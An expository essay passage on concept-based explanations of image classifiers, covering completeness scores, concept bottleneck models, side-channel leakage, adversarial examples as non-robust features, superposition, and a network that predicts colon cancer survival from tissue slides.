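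Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how often objects appear in each set of pictures. Dogs are in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. A method can only label a neuron with a concept that is labeled in the pictures, and if the right concept is missing, it may give the nearest substitute. They recommend using pictures similar to the network's training pictures. That should help, but few large collections have concept labels, so researchers often cannot choose.

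### Splitting a class score into concepts and a residual

Bolei Zhou and colleagues avoided the search for single neurons in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018). In many image classifiers, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output. The weights form a direction in activation space, $w$. Zhou and colleagues found a direction $q_i$ for each labelled concept and wrote the class direction as

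$$w = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r .$$

Here, $s_i$ is the weight of concept $i$, and the residual $r$ is the part of the class direction that the chosen concepts do not capture. The method adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most.

Suppose, for example, that the layer has three neurons and the directions for "street", "car" and "building" are (3, 2, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The "street" direction is then three times the "car" direction plus twice the "building" direction, with a residual of (0, 0, 1). The residual makes up only 7% of the squared length of the "street" direction. In a photograph with activations (1, 1, 1), the "street" score is 6, and the residual contributes 1 point. In a photograph with activations (0, 0, 6), the score is also 6, but all of it comes from the residual. So even if the residual is small on average, the concepts may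 not explain some individual decisions at all.

A small residual can also be meaningless. If the list contains as many independent directions as the layer has neurons, every class direction is a weighted sum of them, so the residual is zero even if the concepts have nothing to do with the class. The residual is informative only when the list has far fewer concepts than the layer has neurons.

Ramaswamy and colleagues raised a different doubt about these decompositions. If we explain "bedroom" by "bed", we seem to assume that the network recognises the bed first and infers the bedroom from it. They therefore measured how easily a simple classifier could learn each concept from a network's activations, using a scale up to 100% that corrects for how rare the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes that these concepts are supposed to explain. For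 "bathroom", the five most important concepts in the decomposition were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom".

They conclude that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easy to learn. This goes too far, because a network can classify reliably by combining several less reliable clues, as the seven bird traits showed. A bathroom may be easy to recognise because it contains many such clues. But the finding also fits the possibility that the network recognises bathrooms by something else, such as tiled surfaces and hard light, and that toilets just tend to be there.

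### The completeness score

None of these methods gives a single figure for how far a whole list suffices. Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), proposed one. They take a trained network and a set of concept directions at one of its layers. For each input they record how strongly it matches each concept and discard everything else in that layer. A small extra network, with 500 hidden neurons, then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the original network turns the rebuilt activations into a label. The completeness score compares the accuracy of this patched network with that of the original:

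$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

$A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores, $A_{\text{network}}$ is the accuracy of the original network, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means the concept scores predict no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they recover all of the network's accuracy.

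In the bird example, the eye stripe identifies 80% of the birds, the network identifies 95%, and a guess is right half the time. If the stripe can be read perfectly from the activations, its completeness score is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.50}{0.95 - 0.50} \approx 0.67 .$$

So a trait that the network ignores would get two thirds of the full score. The score can even rank such a trait above one that the network uses. The network uses the texture "frell", but frell scores only 0.60 when read by an observer who agrees with the network 80% of the time. If we replace the true species in the formula with the network's own decisions, frell still scores 0.60, but the eye stripe, which the network ignores, drops to 0.54. This second version is better for explaining the network.

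Yeh and colleagues reported a completeness score of 0.97 for four concepts in a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The network was right 90% of the time, and the score corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of the concepts were mostly negative phrases and two mostly positive ones. As a check, they added phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average score for "positive" fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with phrases from one negative concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from one positive concept, while it was 0.498 with random sentences. This test is better evidence than the completeness score that the network responds to the concepts, though we would expect almost any working classifier of reviews to react in the same direction.

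This doesn't show that a list drawn up in advance would do as well. A program found the four concepts by searching the network for directions that gave a high completeness score. With only two possible labels, the search can succeed easily, because a single direction representing whatever makes the network output "positive" would score 1. Yeh and colleagues partly guard against this by also rewarding directions whose best examples resemble one another. They add that if concepts that make no sense to people score highly, the network may rely on something hard to explain.

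Ten people took part in a test of whether humans could make sense of the concepts found in a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal. The search had produced 53 concepts, and the test covered three of them. For each concept, participants saw four image patches and had to pick a fifth patch of the same concept from three options. They were right 73% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Results for three concepts are weak evidence about the other 50.

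### Networks that have to decide through concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built human concepts into the network itself, rather than explaining a finished network. The first half of the network turns a photograph into a value for each concept on a list, such as "yes" for black wings or "no" for a hooked beak. The second half predicts a label, such as a species of bird, from these values alone. Training the network requires photographs labeled with both the concepts and the species.

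This design lets a person correct the network. If the first half misses a hooked beak, an expert can change the value to "yes", and the second half will produce a new label from the corrected list. Researchers call this an intervention, and they often use it to test whether the second half works with the concepts. If it does, correcting more values should lead to better labels.

A bottleneck also makes the effect of a missing concept easy to see. If two species have the same value for every concept on the list, the second half gives the same output for both, however different they look. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this effect on two standard datasets, one with 200 bird species and one with 50 kinds of animal. They trained networks with the full lists of 112 and 85 concepts, and then with lists cut to 22 and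 9. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for four kinds of classifier. The side channel in the third row is an extra path that carries 20 unnamed values to the second half.

| | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
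| Simple classifier given the true concept values | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

Making the network decide through human concepts lowers its accuracy by almost nothing with the full lists, but by about 17 points on birds and 24 on animals with the short lists. Putting these accuracies into the formula for completeness gives about 1 for the full lists, and about 0.74 for birds and 0.73 for animals with the short ones. Marcou and colleagues made the short lists by removing concepts from the full ones. So when a fixed list doesn't match a network's accuracy, it may be because the list is too short, and we can't tell from the shortfall alone whether people have, or could form, the missing concepts.

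The bottom row shows that a bottleneck can also fall short by misreading the concepts in the photographs. Given the true values of all 22 concepts, a simple classifier identifies 84.9% of the birds, far more than the ordinary network does, so these misreadings are the main reason the strict bottleneck does badly on birds. A longer list helps partly because the other concepts can make up for a mistake about one of them. On the animals, even perfect readings of the nine concepts give only 76.2%, well below the ordinary network, because the list itself contains too little information.

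We should not make too much of the two scores of 100 either. In the bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept values, even if the bird in one of them is facing away and hides its beak. In both datasets the full list gives each class its own combination of values, so anyone who knows the values can look up the class. The scores show that the table of concepts has no duplicate rows. They don't show that a photograph contains nothing useful beyond the 112 concepts. (The ordinary network doesn't use the concepts at all, yet its accuracy on the birds differs by almost four points between the two conditions, so small differences in the table may not mean much.)

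If a strict bottleneck matches an ordinary network's accuracy, human concepts are enough to do the task equally well, but the ordinary network may not use them.

### What side channels carry

Engineers add side channels because a complete list of concepts is rarely available in real applications, where someone has to think of every useful concept beforehand and label it in thousands of pictures. The side channel restores accuracy, as the table shows, but it also allows the network to make predictions without using the concepts at all.

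Marcou and colleagues saw this happen when they widened the side channel from 20 values to 500 on the short list of birds. Correcting the named concepts then left the accuracy almost unchanged, so the list that people could read had hardly any influence on the label. They prevented this by also training the network on examples with all the concepts set to their true values, and penalising it for wrong labels there. With this training, the network with 20 unnamed values reached over 90% accuracy after someone corrected all 22 concepts. The 22 concepts alone allow at most about 85%, so the side channel must have contributed information that the list lacked.

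*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) introduced a measure of how much a network relies on its side channel. The network runs on each input twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that does not depend on the input, such as its average behaviour over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs that get the same label both times. For example, a bottleneck network might have the eye stripe on its list but follow the unnamed texture through the side channel. Without the side channel, it would give every bird the same answer, and its independence score would be 50%, no better than chance for two species. This is a fairer result than the eye stripe's completeness score of 0.67.

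Networks trained only for accuracy got low independence scores. But they often didn't need the side channel, so low scores alone don't support the argument from partial knowledge. One task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts were the digits themselves, so the list was complete, but the networks still used the side channel heavily. When Debot and Marra added a penalty for relying on it, the more flexible networks did the sums accurately from the digits alone.

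A task with photographs of faces gave a similar result, though the concepts were not sufficient there. The network judged whether a person was young. Without the penalty, it was right 84.94% of the time, and many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed values. With the penalty, it was right 84.75% of the time, and its largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty therefore made the network much more readable while lowering its accuracy by 0.19 points. A network's use of unnamed features is poor evidence that named ones would not have worked, because nothing in training favors features with names.

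A side channel may carry only new combinations of named concepts. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A second half that can only add up weighted concepts can't express this rule, so the network uses the side channel to carry "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Someone who found these two values in the network would see unnamed features, but both can be described briefly using concepts already on the list.

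### How information leaks through the concepts

Even without the side channel, a network may use more than the named concepts to decide. Most bottleneck networks give each concept a soft value, a number between 0 and 1 that counts as "yes" if it is above 0.5. The exact number can carry information beyond that yes or no.

Suppose the bottleneck for the two bird species contains only the eye stripe. For birds with the stripe, the first half could produce 0.9 if the texture points to the first species and 0.6 if it points to the second. For birds without the stripe, it could produce 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. A check that counts any value above 0.5 as a stripe would find the concept right every time. But a sufficiently flexible second half can recover the texture information from the exact value and identify 95% of the birds, compared with 80% from the stripe alone.

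Researchers call this leakage and define it with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity tells us about another. If $C$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}$ the network's number for it and $Y$ the label, there is leakage about the task when

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y).$$

In this example, the true value of the stripe gives 0.28 bits of information about the species, while the network's number for the stripe gives 0.77 bits. The network's number for one concept can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

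In an extreme case, the names of the concepts make no difference. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) examined recent designs that use plain weighted sums to get from image features to concepts and from concepts to the label. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so if the list of concepts is long enough, the two steps can do whatever a single step without concepts could do. When they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and in another test with terms from Roman law, the networks still sorted photographs into 100 classes with an accuracy above 85%.

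This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such a network's accuracy to judge its concepts. A researcher could give one of these networks a list of sensible concepts, see it match an ordinary classifier and conclude that the concepts are complete, even though irrelevant words like "jurisprudentes" would have worked as well. Tapli and colleagues recommend routinely comparing relevant lists with irrelevant ones. They also add a non-linear step to the first half, which stops the two steps from collapsing into one, but soft values could still leak information.

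### Whether leakage is a fault

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that most researchers in this area are wrong to regard leakage as something to eliminate. Real lists are almost always incomplete. If the label depends on something missing from the list, a network can be accurate only if the missing information still reaches its second half. A ban on leakage would therefore produce networks that nobody uses, because people who need accurate labels will not accept a network that is much less accurate than an ordinary one.

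He calls leakage benign if the additional information covers what the list leaves out, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part of the network that changes when someone corrects that concept. He encourages this with the training method that Marcou and colleagues later adapted, which penalises wrong labels after all the concepts are set to their true values.

In his main test, a leaky network identified birds from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. It was right 73.3% of the time, while a strict bottleneck with only the 22 concepts was right 47.6% of the time. Both recognised the concepts about equally well. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two networks. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts, compared with 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting weights. He asks why we should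 call the strict network interpretable but not the leaky one.

One answer is that the five largest weights are a small part of the leaky network. The two accuracies differ by almost 26 points, so the networks must label at least a quarter of the photographs differently. Those differences come largely from the 500 unnamed values, each of which may have a small weight. A person who looked only at the top five concepts would wrongly think the two networks worked in nearly the same way.

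Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a person can't reconstruct the leaky network's reasoning from its concepts. He replies that no network with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. That depends on what we want to explain. A strict bottleneck with yes-or-no values explains all of its own decisions, including the bad ones, because they follow from the values on the list. It can't explain why a bird belongs to its species. The leaky network identifies species more accurately, but part of its behaviour has no explanation in named concepts. His more modest claim, that a partial explanation is still useful, seems right.

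*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-authored, weakens the case for benign leakage. It proves that his two conditions can hold, one exactly and the other as closely as we like, while correcting a concept makes the predictions arbitrarily worse. This can happen because the second half learns to compensate for the first half's mistakes. For example, if the first half often misses the eye stripe in poor light, the second half may learn to compensate whenever the side channel indicates poor light. If an expert then corrects the stripe, the second half still compensates and overshoots.

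To test how common such harm is, they drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts for the bird dataset and trained three networks with each list. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average error. With the training method that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, the networks performed slightly better once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error rose above its starting value at some point during the corrections. A new penalty for such setbacks reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% throughout. Corrections did more harm with lists that left more of the species unexplained.

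The setbacks were small on average, so they would rarely ruin a network in practice. They matter more as evidence about the concept names. If a value named "eye stripe" meant only that the bird has an eye stripe, and the second half of the network used it that way, we would expect a correct value to work at least as well as a wrong one. When the correct value makes things worse, the name doesn't fully describe what the value does. This failure can go unnoticed in a fixed-list measurement, because the network's concept values may agree very well with the labels people have given.

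### How many concepts a person can use

The full lists in the bottleneck experiments had 112 and 85 concepts, and network dissection used 1,197. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether people can work with so many. They recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones that were present. The program added up the weights of the ticked concepts and displayed a score for each of four scenes, and the person then guessed which scene the network had chosen. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

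People given a list of 8 concepts found 71.7% of those present in a photograph, and people given 32 found 56.8%. The median time per photograph rose from 17 seconds to 46. The scene that scored highest on the concepts people ticked matched the network's choice 63% to 65% of the time for lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts. The group with example pictures predicted the network's choice correctly 60% of the time and needed only 12 seconds. Of the people asked which length they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64.

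The study used only photographs for which the explanation was complete, in the sense that it gave the same answer as the network when the concepts were ticked correctly. People still got about a third of the decisions wrong because they misread the pictures. Experts would probably make fewer mistakes. A birdwatcher, for example, can spot a hooked beak faster than someone who has to look up what the term means.

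Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explanations with no more than 32 concepts. That is a limit on how much one person can check in one sitting, and a longer list can still be useful if each decision depends on only a few of its entries. A birdwatcher's field guide describes hundreds of features, but telling two similar species apart may take only three of them.

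## Experiments on image features that people do not use

When a fixed list of concepts leaves a residual, we can't use the list to work out what the residual consists of. To investigate this, some researchers hide or contradict what a person would recognise in a picture, then test what an image classifier can do with the rest.

Many of these experiments use adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds faint noise. To make one, a researcher starts with a photograph that the network labels correctly and picks a wrong class. For each pixel, the researcher calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the network's score for that class, then makes that change. After some rounds, the network usually gives the wrong answer. The researcher strictly limits the changes so that the photograph looks the same to people.

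Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a network computes a score by adding half of them and subtracting the rest. Changing one number can shift the score by at most 255, but changing every number by 4, which is hard to see, can shift it by 12,288. Real networks are more complicated than this, and researchers still disagree about why tiny changes affect them so much.

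### A training set that looks mislabelled

Researchers used to treat adversarial examples mostly as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them work by changing features that really do help to classify ordinary photographs. For two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1, they call a feature $f$ useful if it tends to agree with the label:

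$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all photographs $x$. The feature is also robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the most damaging small alteration $\delta$ to each photograph:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\min_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can make it indicate the wrong class.

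To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. They then picked a random class for each training photograph, altered the photograph until the network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now have the label "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

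The second network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would have given 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. So the alterations did more than exploit quirks of the first network, because training on such quirks should have taught the second network nothing about real deer.

A stricter version assigned labels by a fixed rule instead of at random. For example, every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that learned what cats visibly look like would then call every ordinary cat a deer and get it wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. This result also largely answers the worry that the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features. With larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, sorted into a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial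 Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the patterns are features of the data, not errors. A classifier treats a tail or a pair of ears the same as any other equally predictive pattern. Different networks may learn the same patterns, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. When the researchers trained five network designs on the altered pictures, the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

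The 63.3% measures how well the patterns work alone, not how much a normally trained network depends on them. Adversarial training gives some idea of that dependence. It shows the network altered pictures with their correct labels, so that brittle patterns stop helping. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. A network can therefore reach most of its usual accuracy without relying much on these patterns, even if it uses them when it can.

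Not every adversarial example involves a useful feature. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether alterations that fooled the first copy also affected the others. When each pixel value could change by at most 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of the successful alterations barely affected the other copies. With a limit of 8 levels, that share was only 0.2%. The researchers also designed alterations to fool one copy without affecting the others. After ordinary flips, crops and small rotations, the network went back to the correct label for 86% of these pictures, while standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

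A fault in a single copy gives us no information about deer, and no new concept would help us understand the fault. Such faults matter much more if we want to explain every decision a network could make than if we want to explain only its decisions about photographs that nobody has tampered with.

### Texture and fine detail

Researchers have described some of what networks use in ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a widely used network.

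ResNet-50 could learn to use shape, though. After training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, it went by shape about 81% of the time. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a much larger network, unlike those first tested, went by shape 87% of the time.

In this experiment, the network gave more weight than people do to texture, a familiar feature. People already have names for textures such as elephant skin and the ribbing of a sweater. Texture bias is therefore not good evidence that networks rely on features alien to people, though it is sometimes cited that way.

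Fine detail is a harder case. Any picture can be split into wide wave patterns, which give a slightly blurred version of it, and narrow ones, called high-frequency components, which give faint lines and specks. In *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Haohan Wang and colleagues presented eight CIFAR-10 photographs split in this way. A trained network mislabelled the blurred versions, which people recognise easily, but correctly labelled the fine detail alone, which people can hardly make out. Eight selected photographs show that this can happen, but not that it is common.

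Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, give a better idea of the scale. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right about 10.0% of the photographs, and only the adversarially trained one was right about 4.3%. For the first group, strong filtering of the fine detail cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. For the second group, milder filtering raised it from 0% to 31.8%, so the fine detail had been misleading the network in some of these photographs. (Part of both changes is an effect of selection. If we pick photographs that a network always gets right or always gets wrong, almost any disturbance will move its accuracy towards the middle.)

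Zhang and colleagues then combined the fine detail of misleading photographs with the coarse content of other photographs. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled a misleading photograph from its own parts, the network repeated its mistake 99.9% of the time. The fine detail therefore had its effect only in combination with the outlines and patches of its original photograph. A name like "fine grain" would be incomplete because it leaves out how the detail lines up with the rest of the picture.

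### Whether the patterns are useful for anything else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that being useful for one kind of training is not enough to make a feature real. A meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a deer would also predict the label. They think a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such kinds of training: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise.

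Li and colleagues made two sets of CIFAR-10 pictures, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways, including normal training with labels, and then measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort photographs using what each network had learned. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieves with ordinary pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a harder collection, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. The researchers call non-robust features shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training.

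This is a good reason to doubt that the patterns tell us much about deer in general, but a weaker reason to leave them out of an explanation of a network's decisions. A pattern that barely changes the pixels does little to help a network fill in missing patches, but it can help a network that learns from labels a lot. If the network trained on labels uses the pattern, its decisions depend on it, whether or not the pattern would help the other network.

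Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that the patterns are also unreliable when conditions change. They repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images. On pictures of tissue samples, the network trained on relabelled pictures was right 59% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 89% to 76%, so the brittle patterns helped there. But when the researchers added blur or noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 46% of the time and the ordinary one only 25%.

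People may also be somewhat sensitive to the patterns. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not show a cat, but the researchers had altered one copy to make networks classify it as one. People chose that copy slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

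So people can perceive these alterations to some extent, but a slight bias in forced guesses is far from having a concept that one can use and explain to others. The alterations may also contain faint traces of a cat's outline, in which case people were responding to something they already have words for.

### Features packed into too few dimensions

More recent work looks for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. A layer with 500 neurons can represent more than 500 features if their directions are not quite perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. It works as long as few features are active at once, because each active feature also adds a little to the readings of others.

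Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps slightly with the directions of 50 unrelated features, so that each of them adds a tenth of its own activation to the dog reading. An ordinary photograph activates only a few of them. But someone who raises all 50 by 0.1 adds

$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

to the dog reading. If a real dog produces a reading of 1, the picture is now halfway to "dog" without looking any more like one.

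Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks that represented more features were easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so their evidence there is indirect. Using a tool that breaks a layer's activations down into separate features, they found that strong adversarial examples activated an average of 351 features in a network's last stage, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures.

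On this account, an adversarial alteration could consist of many slight changes to features that each have a simple description, rather than one strange feature that people lack. Gorton and Lewis think this could also explain the relabelling experiment, because the alterations would contain combinations of features that are useful in the ordinary way, but they didn't test this explanation. The alterations must have had something in common with ordinary images of deer that a network could detect, or the second network could not have learned to recognise deer from them.

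*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. In small artificial networks, the researchers could calculate the most effective alteration from the overlaps between features, and a standard search found nearly the same one. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlaps predicted very well how an attack would affect the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at when this layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but predicted little when it had ten (0.16).

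### Artefacts and stand-ins for concepts

Some patterns predict well even though people can't interpret them. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers whether such patterns are real regularities that scientists could investigate or artefacts of the way networks process pictures. Lens flare, for instance, is an artefact because light bouncing around inside the camera creates bright spots in the photograph that weren't in the scene.

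He does not think we should simply discard artefacts. Someone who understands lens flare can use it to work out where the sun was, while someone who doesn't may mistake it for an object. Using the patterns without a theory of where they come from would therefore be risky, but discarding them could lose real information.

The experimental results on his question are mixed. If a pattern comes from the data, networks of different designs should learn it, and Ilyas and colleagues reported that they often do. If it reflects something important about deer, it should also help with other tasks, and Li and colleagues found that it mostly doesn't. A pattern could also be real but have nothing to do with deer, for example if it came from the cameras or from the way someone shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. This difference is crucial for biology, but we would need the pattern in either case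 to explain why a network labeled a photograph "deer".

Boge's idea of proxies, which serve some of the functions of a concept without its full meaning, leads to a related worry that a network may succeed because it tracks something real and important that researchers can't see. Scientists could then get accurate predictions without understanding what they are based on. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2023) contrasts this with the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it. Researchers often mention Hans to warn that a network may succeed by using an irrelevant cue, such as snow behind a wolf.

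This could happen, but the relabelling experiment is weak evidence that it has. Freiesleben notes that Buckner and Boge both draw on that experiment, which did not isolate any individual pattern, let alone show that one stands in for a scientific concept.

### From unfamiliar to indescribable

Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. The experiments support this well if "meaningful" refers to the concepts people already use for pictures. Networks can classify photographs using patterns that people don't notice, so an explanation that lists only ears, tails and wheels would leave out part of what the networks use.

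"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes the patterns as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a feature can be extremely brittle and still have a short description. One example is whether the brightness values in a picture add up to an even number, which changes if a single value changes by one level. This property is useless for recognising what is in the picture, but it is easy to understand. A pattern that is invisible in a photograph might be obvious in a graph of the photograph's spatial frequencies.

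None of these experiments tested whether people could learn to describe the patterns. The relabelling experiment used all of them at once, and nobody knows whether the 63.3% came from a dozen patterns or from many thousands. Naming a dozen would be manageable, but there may be too many to name if there are thousands and each depends on how fine detail lines up with a particular outline.

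## Scientific and medical cases in which networks found what specialists had not named

Identifying an unnamed feature that a network uses is more useful in medicine than in telling deer from trucks, because a feature that predicts the course of a disease may help explain the disease. In each of the following cases, a network did something that specialists could not account for, and people then looked for the feature responsible.

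### Predicting survival from slides of colon cancer

After a surgeon removes a colon tumour, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. The pathologist records how deeply the tumour has grown, whether it has reached the lymph nodes, how abnormal its cells look (its grade) and a few other features. Doctors use this record to decide who needs chemotherapy, but patients with very similar records can fare very differently.

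Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, used two networks to predict survival from tissue slides alone. The first, trained on outlines drawn by pathologists, found the tumour on each slide. The second received small square patches of the tumour and learned only from how long each patient had lived before dying of the disease, without being told which features of the tissue to use. The training slides came from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, and the researchers tested the system on 1,239 other patients from the same years and 738 from later years.

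They measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is roughly the chance that a patient who died of the disease within five years has a higher risk score than one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The network scored 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the second. Its predictions were far from perfect, but they added information to the existing record. Among stage III patients in the first group, 41% of those it rated high risk survived the disease for five years, compared with 76% of those it rated low risk.

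Wulczyn and colleagues then tried to predict the network's scores from nine features in the patients' records, including age, grade, depth and lymph nodes. They reported the share of the variance that these features explain, which for a score $s_i$ and a prediction $\hat{s}_i$ is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. (They used a version that corrects for the number of features.) The result was 18% in both groups. Unlike the completeness score, which compares accuracies, this figure measures how well the features reproduce the network's own output.

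The 18% covers only the features in the records, not every feature pathologists can name. Wulczyn and colleagues could not test several features that pathologists already use, such as tumour budding (tiny groups of cells breaking away from the tumour), immune cells inside the tumour and certain mutations. A longer list of existing concepts would probably have explained more.

### Sorting the tissue into 200 clusters

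To find features that were not in the records, the researchers used a different network, which had learned to judge whether ordinary, non-medical photographs look alike. It turned each patch of tumour into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking patches got similar lists. They then ran a standard procedure called k-means on 100,000 patches. It starts with 200 points in the space of these lists, assigns each patch to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its patches, and repeats until little changes. (They had tried numbers from 10 to 500, and 200 worked best.)

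This gave 200 clusters of similar-looking tissue. Each patient could then be described by the percentage of their tumour in each cluster. These percentages explained 73% of the variance in the network's scores in the first test group and 80% in the second. Ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%.

The last column shows what these shares would mean for decisions if the scores followed a bell curve and doctors split the patients at the middle into high and low risk. It gives the percentage of patients whom the listed features would put in the same risk group as the network. Guessing would match the network for 50% of patients.

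| | Variance explained, first group | Variance explained, second group | Same side as the network (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine features from the records | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| Ten clusters | 57% | 61% | 77–79% |
| All 200 clusters | 73% | 80% | 83–85% |

So even with all 200 clusters, about one patient in six would land on the wrong side. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that roughly 20% of the variance remains unexplained and suggest that clusters from other networks might explain some of it. They also fitted the cluster weights separately in each test group, so we don't know how well one fixed formula would predict new patients' scores.

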